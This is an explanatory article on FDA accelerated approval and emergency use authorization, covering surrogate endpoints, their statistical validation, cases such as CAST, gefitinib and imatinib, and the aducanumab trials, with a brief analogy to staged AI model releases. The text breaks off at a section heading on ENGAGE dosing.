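# Accelerated approval and emergency authorization: acting on early evidence in medicine and AI

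## How drugs are tested in stages and which steps the faster routes shorten

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. Gathering that evidence takes years. Patients with a fatal disease may not live that long, and a country in an epidemic may be unwilling to wait, so US law provides two faster routes. Under accelerated approval, FDA approves a drug for a serious condition because it improves an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and the company must prove the benefit later. Under an emergency use authorization (EUA), FDA temporarily permits an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. Both routes let people use a product while some of the usual evidence is still missing. Companies that build AI models face a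 similar choice when they decide how long to observe a new model with a small group of users before releasing it to everyone.

### From the first volunteers to the pharmacy

Testing in people starts only after laboratory and animal work. The company sends FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and study plans. The agency then has 30 days to review them and can stop the trial from starting if it sees an unreasonable risk. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months, according to *Step 3*, FDA's public guide to clinical research. The participants are often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in patients who have the cancer being studied. Researchers learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and which side effects come on quickly, but little about whether it works.

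Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. Researchers look for signs that the drug works and for common short-term side effects, but a few hundred patients are too few to establish whether it helps. Phase 3 tests that in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years and also provides most of the safety data. Companies generally run the phases in order, but *Phases of an investigation*, the regulation in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations) that defines them, allows them to overlap.

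By FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs go on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. On those numbers a good phase 2 result is weak evidence by itself, because most of the drugs that earn a phase 3 trial never get past it. (Companies also drop drugs for business reasons, so not every one of these is a drug that failed to work.)

Even phase 3 trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. If all 3,000 people in a large trial take the drug, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. If no case appears, researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 1 in 1,000. In practice, the trial is even less likely to detect the harm, because some participants get a placebo or another treatment. A two-year trial will also miss a harm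 that takes five years to appear, however many patients enroll.

If phase 3 goes well, the company files a marketing application, and FDA's reviewers decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. After approval, phase 4 studies include several thousand patients, and FDA monitors the drug's safety, partly to catch effects that the earlier trials were too small or too short to reveal. Every stage therefore has its own observation period, the time during which someone watches for effects before the drug is used more widely.

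### What counts as proof

In 1938 Congress first required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe, and in 1962 it added effectiveness, as William Hubbard, a former FDA associate commissioner, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023). The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. In practice, these investigations need a clear protocol, a proper control group, a way of assigning patients that limits bias, and reliable measures of response.

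FDA long read the plural "investigations" to mean that it should normally require two such trials. By convention, a trial of a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of favoring the drug by luck. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025 × 0.025, which reduces the number of false positives per 10,000 useless drugs from 250 to about 6. Prasad and Makary (2026) gave these figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, when they announced that FDA would stop asking for the second trial by default. Makary was then FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its center for biological products. Since 1997 the law had already let FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on related drugs or on how the drug acts in the body, and the agency did so for most cancer approvals. They argued that companies now know so much biology before phase 3 that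 few of the drugs they test are ineffective.

How much a second trial matters depends on how likely the drug was to work before testing. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, one trial per drug will pass 90 of the drugs that work and about 22 of the 900 that don't, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. Requiring two trials lowers that share to below 1%. But if half of the 1,000 drugs work, a single trial already keeps it to about 3%. FDA acknowledged this problem in its revised draft guidance of June 2026, warning that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when a drug was unlikely to work in the first place, according to the law firm advisory Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The single-trial policy is changing the ordinary standard from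 which the faster routes depart. Former senior FDA officials interviewed by Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

### Accelerated approval

The first of the two routes grew out of the AIDS epidemic. In the late 1980s, early studies suggested that an experimental drug, ddI, might help patients who could not tolerate other medicines. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's history *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), FDA regulators were wary of it. Anthony Fauci, who led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, proposed a "parallel track" on which eligible patients could get ddI while the trials went on, and FDA adopted the idea after President George H. W. Bush backed it. Some health officials worried that desperate patients would take undue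 risks. They also worried that patients who could get a drug without joining a trial would have less reason to join one, and without volunteers the trials could not show whether the drug worked.

FDA based a general rule on the AIDS experience in 1992. Congress wrote the rule into law in 1997 and amended it in 2012, telling FDA to consider how severe, rare or common a condition is and whether other treatments exist. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, FDA may approve a drug for a serious or life-threatening condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

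That phrase relies on the distinction between clinical and surrogate endpoints. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that researchers can read sooner. In many cancers, for example, doctors can soon see whether a tumor has shrunk, but detecting a difference in survival may take a longer and larger trial. The law also accepts an early clinical endpoint, such as short-term improvement in a chronic disease, if it is reasonably likely to predict lasting improvement.

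Congress kept the substantial evidence standard for accelerated approval, and FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, repeats that these drugs must meet the same standards of safety and effectiveness as any other. A company still needs adequate and well-controlled trials to show that its drug changes the surrogate, but FDA may rely on other kinds of evidence, such as population studies or knowledge of the disease, to link the surrogate to the patient's health. A cancer drug can therefore be approved with excellent proof that it shrinks tumors but only a reasoned guess that patients will live longer.

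After accelerated approval, the company must complete a confirmatory trial to show that the expected benefit is real. If the trial succeeds, FDA changes the approval to a traditional one, a step known as conversion. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, FDA may withdraw approval for the drug or for that use. A 2022 reform law strengthened its authority to do so.

Accelerated approval is used often, though it is not the usual route. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. They also report an estimate by the drugmaker Merck that accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

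FDA also accepts a surrogate for traditional approval once researchers have validated it by showing that it reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Over the past two decades, most of the agency's approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals of additional uses that rested on surrogates, according to a study covered in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. In those cases the company got permanent permission based on an early measure, without the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval normally requires.

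Two other FDA programs, priority review and breakthrough therapy designation, speed up the agency's review or its advice to the company without changing the standard of proof.

### Emergency use authorization

Emergency authorization grew out of fear of bioterrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and other countermeasures. Some of these would still be in testing when an attack came, so Congress also let FDA authorize unapproved products in an emergency. According to FDLI, lawmakers were thinking far more about attacks than natural pandemics. FDA used the power sparingly for years, issuing 22 authorizations during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. By September 2021, it had issued well over 400 for COVID-19.

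Everything starts with a declaration. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must declare that circumstances justify emergency use, after a finding of an actual or potential emergency or of a material threat. FDA may then authorize a product if it concludes that:

- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
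- it is reasonable to believe, on all the evidence available, that the product "may be effective";
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

"May be effective" is a much lower standard than substantial evidence. FDA has to consider controlled trials only "if available", so in principle it can authorize a product that has never been through one. The decision depends largely on the balance of benefits and risks, which lets the agency ask for more evidence when more is at stake. For COVID-19 vaccines, which would go to millions of healthy people, FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021) called for clear and compelling results from at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, a standard set by FDA rather than Congress.

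The emergency authorization law contains no equivalent of the confirmatory trial. As far as circumstances allow, FDA must arrange for side effects to be reported and for patients to be told what is still unknown and that they may refuse the product. FDA decides whether anyone must collect data on effectiveness. People who take an authorized product do not count as subjects of a clinical investigation, so a million doses may teach researchers little about whether it works unless someone also sets up a study. FDA must review each authorization periodically, and after a year the Secretary must explain to the company in writing what is preventing full approval.

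An authorization lasts until FDA revokes it or the emergency-use declaration ends. That declaration is separate from the better-known public health emergency declaration and can remain in effect after the latter ends.

### What gets shorter

"Faster" covers three different changes to the ordinary sequence, and they go wrong in different ways.

One way to shorten testing is to measure a surrogate, such as tumor size, instead of waiting for the clinical endpoint, such as survival. The danger is that a drug may improve the surrogate without improving the endpoint. More data on the surrogate cannot rule this out, because smaller tumors in ten thousand patients would not show whether any of them will live longer.

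Another shortcut is to observe participants for less time, though researchers may still measure the right outcome. The makers of the first COVID-19 vaccines counted cases of illness, which is a clinical endpoint, but shortened the follow-up. Short follow-up hides harms that appear late and any fading of the benefits. More time fixes this problem, provided someone keeps monitoring the effects.

The remaining change is that a drug is widely used before its benefit is confirmed. This adds no error to the existing evidence, but any error affects more people with each month that confirmation takes. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), another draft guidance, puts the median wait in cancer at about three years. Wide use can also delay confirmation, for the reason health officials gave about ddI. The draft says that placebo-controlled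 trials in particular may be hard to run if they are not underway when the drug is approved, and that in some cases FDA may want every patient enrolled by then.

These changes often come together. Accelerated approval combines an earlier measure with wide use before confirmation, and because its trials are generally smaller or shorter than usual, FDA also knows less about rare and delayed harms. Emergency authorization always involves wide use before the ordinary proof is in, usually with short observation and sometimes with an early measure too. An early measure and a short observation period can be hard to tell apart. For example, FDA gave accelerated approval to a treatment for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare brain disease in boys, based on the right measure, survival without major disability, taken early, at 24 months. It required the company to confirm that outcome over the long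 term.

The table compares the two faster routes with the ordinary one. Deferred evidence is evidence that FDA would normally want before release but that is collected afterward.

| Route | Standard of proof | Deferred evidence | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional approval | Substantial evidence of benefit, on a clinical endpoint or a validated surrogate | None by design, though rare and late harms may emerge only in use | No set end; it lasts unless FDA withdraws it or the company gives it up |
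| Accelerated approval | Substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate or early clinical endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Proof of the clinical benefit, and often information on rare or delayed harms | No set end; conversion makes it traditional, and FDA may withdraw it if the confirmatory trial fails or stalls |
| Emergency use authorization | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective, with benefits that outweigh risks and no adequate alternative | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, and usually longer safety follow-up | The end of the emergency-use declaration, or revocation by FDA |

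## Surrogate endpoints as early stand-ins for patient benefit

Accelerated approval depends on finding a surrogate that predicts how patients will fare later. A surrogate gives an answer sooner, and it can also make a trial smaller because researchers learn something from every participant instead of waiting for a rare event. For example, the bacterium group B streptococcus causes invasive disease in about 1 to 3 of every 1,000 newborns. A vaccine trial that counted those cases would have to be very large, as Gilbert, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap*. Companies developing a vaccine for pregnant women therefore plan to measure antibodies in umbilical cord blood.

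Some surrogates let researchers do without a control group. Tumors very rarely shrink on their own, so if one shrinks during treatment, the drug probably caused it, as the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research (2014) points out. To measure a drug's effect on survival, researchers need a control group of similar patients, because a patient who lives for two years on a new drug might have lived just as long without it.

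### When the surrogate improves and more patients die

The best-known failure of a surrogate came from heart medicine, a few years before accelerated approval existed. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. FDA approved three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, because they suppressed abnormal rhythms, according to Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*.

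There was reason to doubt that steadying the heartbeat would save lives. Beta-blockers reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they do much more than steady the heartbeat, and no trial of another rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit. Most of those trials were small, though, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a large one, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Researchers began enrolling patients at 27 centers in June 1987, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

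The researchers first gave every patient one or more of the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats became less frequent. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had qualified, and the researchers had randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone being compared. Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in April 1989 and stopped the moricizine part of the trial in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

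Molenberghs and colleagues trace such failures to the belief that a measure associated with an outcome can replace it. Extra beats did predict death, but they could have been a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would leave the damage in place. The drugs could also have harmed the heart in ways that a count of extra beats would not reveal. Doctors needed to know whether a drug's effect on the beats predicted its effect on survival, which they could not learn by observing which patients had more beats and which died.

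Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate endpoint but worsens the outcome that matters to patients. This can happen even when the surrogate predicts survival well in every group of patients.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumors shrink | 100 | 400 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (20%) | 140 (35%) |
| Patients whose tumors do not shrink | 900 | 600 |
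| Deaths among them | 450 (50%) | 390 (65%) |
| Total deaths | 470 | 530 |

The drug quadruples the number of patients whose tumors shrink, and in both groups those patients are much less likely to die than the others. Yet 60 more people die with the drug. Shrinking a tumor does save lives in this example, because deaths would fall from 470 to 380 if the drug did nothing else. But the drug is also toxic enough to raise everyone's risk of death by 15 percentage points, which adds 150 deaths, more than the 90 prevented by shrinking tumors. Any toxicity that raised the risk by more than 9 points would have increased total deaths.

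A surrogate usually doesn't reveal this kind of harm because researchers choose something on the path by which they expect the drug to help, such as tumor size. If the drug damages the heart or liver, it does so by another path, so the tumor measurements look just as good. Researchers can monitor other early markers for toxicity, but only for harms they have thought to look for, and the small, short trials that surrogates make possible often miss the rest.

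### Prentice's criteria

In the year of the first CAST results, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Let Z stand for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of T among patients who receive treatment Z. The definition requires that the treatment leave the surrogate unchanged, f(S | Z) = f(S), if and only if it leaves the true endpoint unchanged, f(T | Z) = f(T).

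Nobody can check this directly without a large number of trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out the four working criteria that researchers use instead:

- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
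- Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last criterion requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment. The imaginary cancer drug meets the other three but fails this one, because among patients whose tumors shrank, 35% died with the drug and 20% without it. Prentice warned of the same problem in real cancer trials, where tumor response cannot stand in for survival if the treatments have life-threatening toxic effects that do not act through the tumor.

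A measure can be a good surrogate in trials of one kind of treatment and a bad one in trials of another. Prentice's example was blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease in comparisons of blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to in comparisons of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

The criteria are hard to use. To show that a treatment affects survival, researchers have to run the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. They also can't prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect just because they find no effect that it leaves unexplained, since a small trial will often miss one. The statistician Laurence Freedman and his colleagues suggested estimating the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains as 1 − β_S/β, where β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. A perfect surrogate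 would score 1. But when Buyse and colleagues applied the formula to two ovarian cancer trials, they got 1.34, which is impossible for a proportion.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed treating each trial as one data point. Trial i yields an estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and another of its effect on the true endpoint, βᵢ. Researchers then fit a line through the points from many trials:

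βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, when effects on the surrogate do not help predict effects on patients, to 1, when the prediction is perfect. In the simplest version, it equals d_ab² / (d_aa × d_bb), where d_aa and d_bb are the variances of the two effects across trials and d_ab is their covariance. A separate, patient-level R² measures how strongly the two endpoints are associated in individuals after adjusting for treatment.

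Even when R² is high, an improvement in the surrogate may not predict a benefit to patients. If higher values are better on both endpoints and λ₀ is below zero, a small improvement predicts harm and only a larger one predicts benefit.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was time to cancer progression, and the true endpoint was survival. Four trials are too few for a regression, so they split the two largest by treatment center, which gave them 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the patient-level R² was 0.89, and they concluded that progression could stand in for survival. A surrogate that occurs shortly before the final outcome is likely to predict it well but saves little time, and in these trials most patients died within a year of progression.

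Their other example was a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. They asked whether the change in a patient's eyesight after 6 months could stand in for the change after 12. The R² was 0.69 across treatment centers and 0.48 across patients, and they judged both too low for the surrogate to be reliable, even though it differed from the final measurement only in timing.

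A surrogate can also predict survival well among individual patients but poorly across trials. *Overall Response Rate, Progression-Free Survival, and Overall Survival* (Blumenthal, Karuri and colleagues, 2015), an analysis by FDA researchers, pooled 14 randomized trials in advanced lung cancer. Patients whose tumors responded had a 60% lower death rate than those whose tumors did not, yet the trial-level R² between response and survival was only 0.09, as The Hospitalist reported. New drugs that shrank more tumors were hardly more likely to extend lives. Response did predict how long patients went without progression, with an R² of 0.89, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

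One explanation is that patients who respond are often healthier to begin with, and a patient has to live long enough for a scan to show a response. Another, suggested by Blumenthal and colleagues, is that many patients in the comparison groups later switched to the new drug or received other treatments, which could have hidden a real difference in survival. The low R² therefore does not prove that tumor response is a useless surrogate, but it gives regulators little reason to rely on tumor response.

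The result also depends on the type of drug, as Prentice had argued. In a newer analysis of 13 trials of immunotherapy for metastatic lung cancer, with 9,285 patients, the R² between response and survival was 0.61, according to The ASCO Post. The 95% confidence interval was 0.32 to 0.84, so even this much data left much uncertainty about how well response predicts survival.

### Gefitinib and imatinib

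In 2003, FDA gave accelerated approval to gefitinib, a pill for advanced lung cancer. Tumors had shrunk in about 10.6% of patients, and FDA considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Confirmatory trials then failed to show that patients in general lived longer, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework*.

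Gefitinib blocks a protein called EGFR. In patients whose tumors had a mutation in the EGFR gene, it shrank many more tumors and clearly extended survival. Li and colleagues conclude that a surrogate can be valid for one group of patients and invalid for another. A simpler reading is that tumor response was a fair guide for everyone, but the benefit was too diluted to detect. If one patient in nine responds and gains nine months of life, the average gain across all patients is one month, which a trial can easily miss. On that reading, the mistake was approving the drug for everyone when the low response rate was a sign that it worked in only a few patients.

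Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, is a case where surrogate endpoints successfully predicted patient benefit. FDA gave it accelerated approval for chronic myeloid leukemia because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced the number of cells with the disease's characteristic genetic abnormality. Long-term studies later showed that patients lived longer and went longer without their disease progressing, as Hsiao and Parast (2026) note in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*. Researchers had good reason to expect this because imatinib blocks BCR-ABL, the abnormal protein that drives the disease. The amount of BCR-ABL genetic material in the blood also closely tracks how much disease remains, so the surrogate was unlikely to improve unless the patient did too.

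Most surrogates are only partly reliable. During the AIDS epidemic, regulators relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. These counts were less misleading than extra heartbeats had been for cardiologists, but they accounted for only part of the treatment's benefit to patients.

### How often approvals rest on surrogates

Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals, and tumor response is the usual surrogate. RAPS covered a study of two decades of approvals, which found that the number of cancer approvals based on response rates is rising. The surrogates for other diseases vary more. For instance, FDA has accepted levels of amyloid plaque in the brain for an Alzheimer's drug and levels of the protein dystrophin for a muscular dystrophy drug.

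*Regulatory and Clinical Outcomes of Nononcology Accelerated Approvals* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) covers all 50 accelerated approvals of non-cancer products from 2013 to 2024, out of 206 accelerated approvals in total. The products treated or prevented 26 diseases and included 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological conditions. Companies used 22 different surrogate or intermediate endpoints in the 82 studies behind the approvals, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025).

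Accelerated approval exists so that FDA can initially approve products based on surrogates. But by the end of the study, FDA had converted 19 of the 50 products to traditional approval, and 10 of those conversions were also based on surrogates. For 7 products, the company used the same endpoint in the confirmatory trial as in the original one. Where that endpoint was a surrogate, the new trial could show only that the drug still changed the surrogate, not whether patients felt better or lived longer.

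Liu objected to this practice in an interview for *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025). He said that the FDA cannot demand further trials after conversion and that companies have little reason to run one that might fail. He also pointed out that about a third of the original trials had a clinical outcome among their main endpoints, which he took to mean that the clinical results were probably too weak to support regular approval.

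Surrogate endpoints often lack evidence that they predict patient benefit. Researchers found no pooled analyses of trials for 59% of the surrogates used in more than three dozen chronic non-cancer conditions, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*. Few of the existing analyses reported strong evidence linking a surrogate to clinical outcomes.

The situation is similar in England and Wales, where a national body, NICE, decides whether the health service should pay for a drug. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2024), in *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment*, reviewed NICE's recent cancer appraisals and found 37 uses of a surrogate. Companies offered evidence from randomized trials for 11, observational studies for 7, clinical opinion for 12 and nothing for the other 7.

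### Newer ways to test a surrogate

A surrogate that worked in past trials may fail in a new one with a different drug or different patients. Hsiao and Parast (2026) try to quantify that risk. They use several completed trials with data on both the surrogate and the true outcome to estimate how the outcome depends on the surrogate in treated and untreated patients. They also estimate how much those two relationships vary from trial to trial.

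For a new trial that has measured only the surrogate, they then simulate hundreds of versions of the missing outcomes, letting the relationships change about as much as they did in the past. The share of simulations in which the treatment does harm estimates P(Δ < 0), where Δ is the treatment's true effect on the outcome. They call this the "resilience probability", although a low value is reassuring. An earlier version, from 2025, needed only one completed trial, but researchers had to guess how much the relationships might change.

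Li and colleagues address the problem that gefitinib raised. Their method divides a treatment's effect on survival into a part that passes through the surrogate and a part that does not, and estimates both for different kinds of patients. It then sorts patients into groups that doctors could recognize, so the FDA could in principle accept a surrogate for some patients and refuse it for others. They tested the method on data from a large HIV trial.

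Both methods have limits that matter for accelerated approval. Hsiao and Parast's method requires earlier trials that resemble the new one, and a drug that works in a new way may behave differently from the drugs in those trials. Li and colleagues' method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the surrogate and survival. Randomization cannot guarantee this because researchers can randomize the drug but not the surrogate result. If fitter patients are more likely both to respond and to survive, and nobody has measured fitness properly, the method will overestimate the surrogate's value.

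### Why FDA accepts surrogates that nobody has validated

The main argument for accepting unproven surrogates is that validation takes time that patients lack. Researchers can calculate a trial-level R² only after many trials have followed patients to the final outcome. A disease with no good treatment has few such trials. If FDA required validated surrogates, the patients with the fewest treatment options would therefore wait longest for new drugs.

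According to Friends of Cancer Research, FDA approved cancer drugs based on tumor response in the 1970s and early 1980s, but in the mid-1980s, on the advice of its outside experts, it began asking for evidence of longer survival or better symptoms. The AIDS epidemic made FDA more willing to accept surrogates because they let it release drugs sooner to the patients who were demanding them, Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Precision Medicine Online.

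Accelerated approval can give patients a drug that works, such as imatinib, years earlier than they would otherwise have had it. For the 50 non-cancer products, the companies' plans implied a median of 4.6 years between accelerated approval and submission of the confirmatory trial. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025), a health policy institute that calls the program "incredibly successful", reports that FDA had converted half of all accelerated approvals to full approval by the end of 2021, after a median of 3.2 years. But the conversion rate is a generous measure of success, since FDA based about half of the non-cancer conversions on surrogates.

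For some products, a surrogate is the only evidence of effectiveness available. No company has run a trial large enough to show that a group B streptococcus vaccine prevents disease in newborns, and Gilbert and colleagues, two of whom work at the FDA, don't expect one soon. They propose using observational studies of unvaccinated mothers and babies to estimate the risk of disease at each antibody level. Researchers would then measure antibodies in a randomized vaccine trial and predict how many cases the vaccine would prevent.

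The calculation allows for the possibility that antibodies capture only part of the vaccine's effect, or that the babies in the trial differ from those in the earlier studies. It produces a cautious lower bound on the benefit, and the vaccine would qualify for provisional approval only if that bound exceeded a minimum agreed with regulators in advance. After approval, the company would still have to show that vaccinated mothers' babies get sick less often.

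## The aducanumab approval

In June 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, because it removes amyloid plaques from the brain. Companies normally rely on a surrogate measure like plaque removal before they know whether a drug helps patients, but two large trials of aducanumab had already measured how patients fared, with conflicting results.

The biotechnology company Biogen developed aducanumab, an antibody that patients receive by infusion every four weeks. It binds to amyloid beta, a protein that collects into plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe that amyloid starts the damage, because plaques can form 20 years before symptoms and some families inherit the disease through mutations that affect amyloid. But UW SISCER's *Aducanumab Case Study* (2022), from a University of Washington program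 in statistics, lists 244 compounds that failed in Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2014, including 26 that targeted amyloid. About 6.2 million Americans had Alzheimer's dementia, and FDA had not approved a novel drug for it since 2003.

### Two identical trials

The first encouraging results came from a phase 1 study of 196 patients (FDA, 2021). Higher doses removed more plaque, and after a year the patients on 10 mg per kilogram of body weight had declined less than those on placebo. Biogen then went straight to phase 3, although it had designed the phase 1 study to test safety and only 23 patients in the 10 mg group had a final score on the main clinical scale.

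In 2015, Biogen started two trials with the same design, called EMERGE and ENGAGE. Together they included about 3,300 patients aged 50 to 85 who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and amyloid visible on a brain scan. In each trial, it randomly assigned a third of the patients to a placebo, a third to a low dose and a third to a high dose, and planned to compare the groups after 78 weeks.

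The main outcome was a clinical endpoint, the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe impairment). The six ratings are added to give a total from 0 to 18. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points and made the trials large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.5 points.

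### How a futility analysis stopped them

A futility analysis is an early look at a trial's data to see whether the trial still has a reasonable chance of succeeding. If it doesn't, stopping the trial spares patients the risks of a drug that probably doesn't work. An independent committee reviews the data so that the company and the trial's doctors don't learn who is getting the drug.

The usual measure is conditional power, which is the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the results so far. In its simplest form, the formula is:

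CP = 1 − Φ[(1.96 − Z√t − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t)]

Here Z is the test statistic so far, t is the fraction of the data already collected, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term θ is the test statistic that a complete trial would produce on average if the drug had a given effect. Statisticians have to assume that effect because they don't know how well the drug will work in patients who have not finished the trial.

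Suppose a trial is halfway through and Z is 1.5. If the drug keeps working as well as it has so far, θ is 1.5/√0.5, or 2.12, and conditional power is 59%. If the drug does nothing from then on, θ is 0 and conditional power is 10%.

Biogen planned to stop if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. It projected the missing results from the two trials' pooled effect, assuming that identical trials would have similar results. In the interim data, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. Pooling largely canceled out these effects, conditional power fell below 20% in every case, and Biogen stopped both trials on March 21, 2019.

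Biogen later repeated the calculation using each trial's own data. The high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and a 0% chance in ENGAGE. Under the same 20% rule, the trials would have continued. FDA and Biogen agreed in June 2019 that it would have been better not to declare futility. That was a good reason to look at EMERGE again, but ENGAGE looked no more promising than it had in the first calculation.

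### The final results

The interim analysis used data up to December 26, 2018, but both trials continued until the announcement in March, so the final dataset had 65% more observations. Biogen analyzed it using the method it had chosen in advance and found a statistically significant benefit in one group.

| Trial and dose | Decline compared with placebo (points) | p-value | Reduction in amyloid signal compared with placebo |
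|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, low | −0.26 (15% less decline) | 0.090 | 0.179 |
| EMERGE, high | −0.39 (22% less decline) | 0.012 | 0.278 |
| ENGAGE, low | −0.18 (12% less decline) | 0.225 | 0.167 |
| ENGAGE, high | +0.03 (2% more decline) | 0.833 | 0.232 |

The amyloid figures come from brain scans of about a third of the patients, and all four reductions were very unlikely to be due to chance. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose also did significantly better than those on placebo on three other measures of thinking and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, patients on either dose did not do significantly better on any of these measures.

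Even the EMERGE result was small, a difference of 0.39 points from placebo on an 18-point scale. The Associated Press's *FDA panel reviews 1st new Alzheimer's drug in 2 decades* (2020) noted that it was unclear what this would mean for a patient's ability to live independently or recognize family members. Patients on placebo lost 1.74 points in 18 months, so if they declined at a steady rate, the drug delayed decline by about four months.

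A simple way to combine the trials is to average the two high-dose results, giving more weight to the more precise one. This gives a benefit of 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.38 to a harm of 0.04, so the trials together are compatible with a small benefit or none. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two results about one time in twenty, so they may have differed only by chance.

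### Whether ENGAGE patients got too little of the drug

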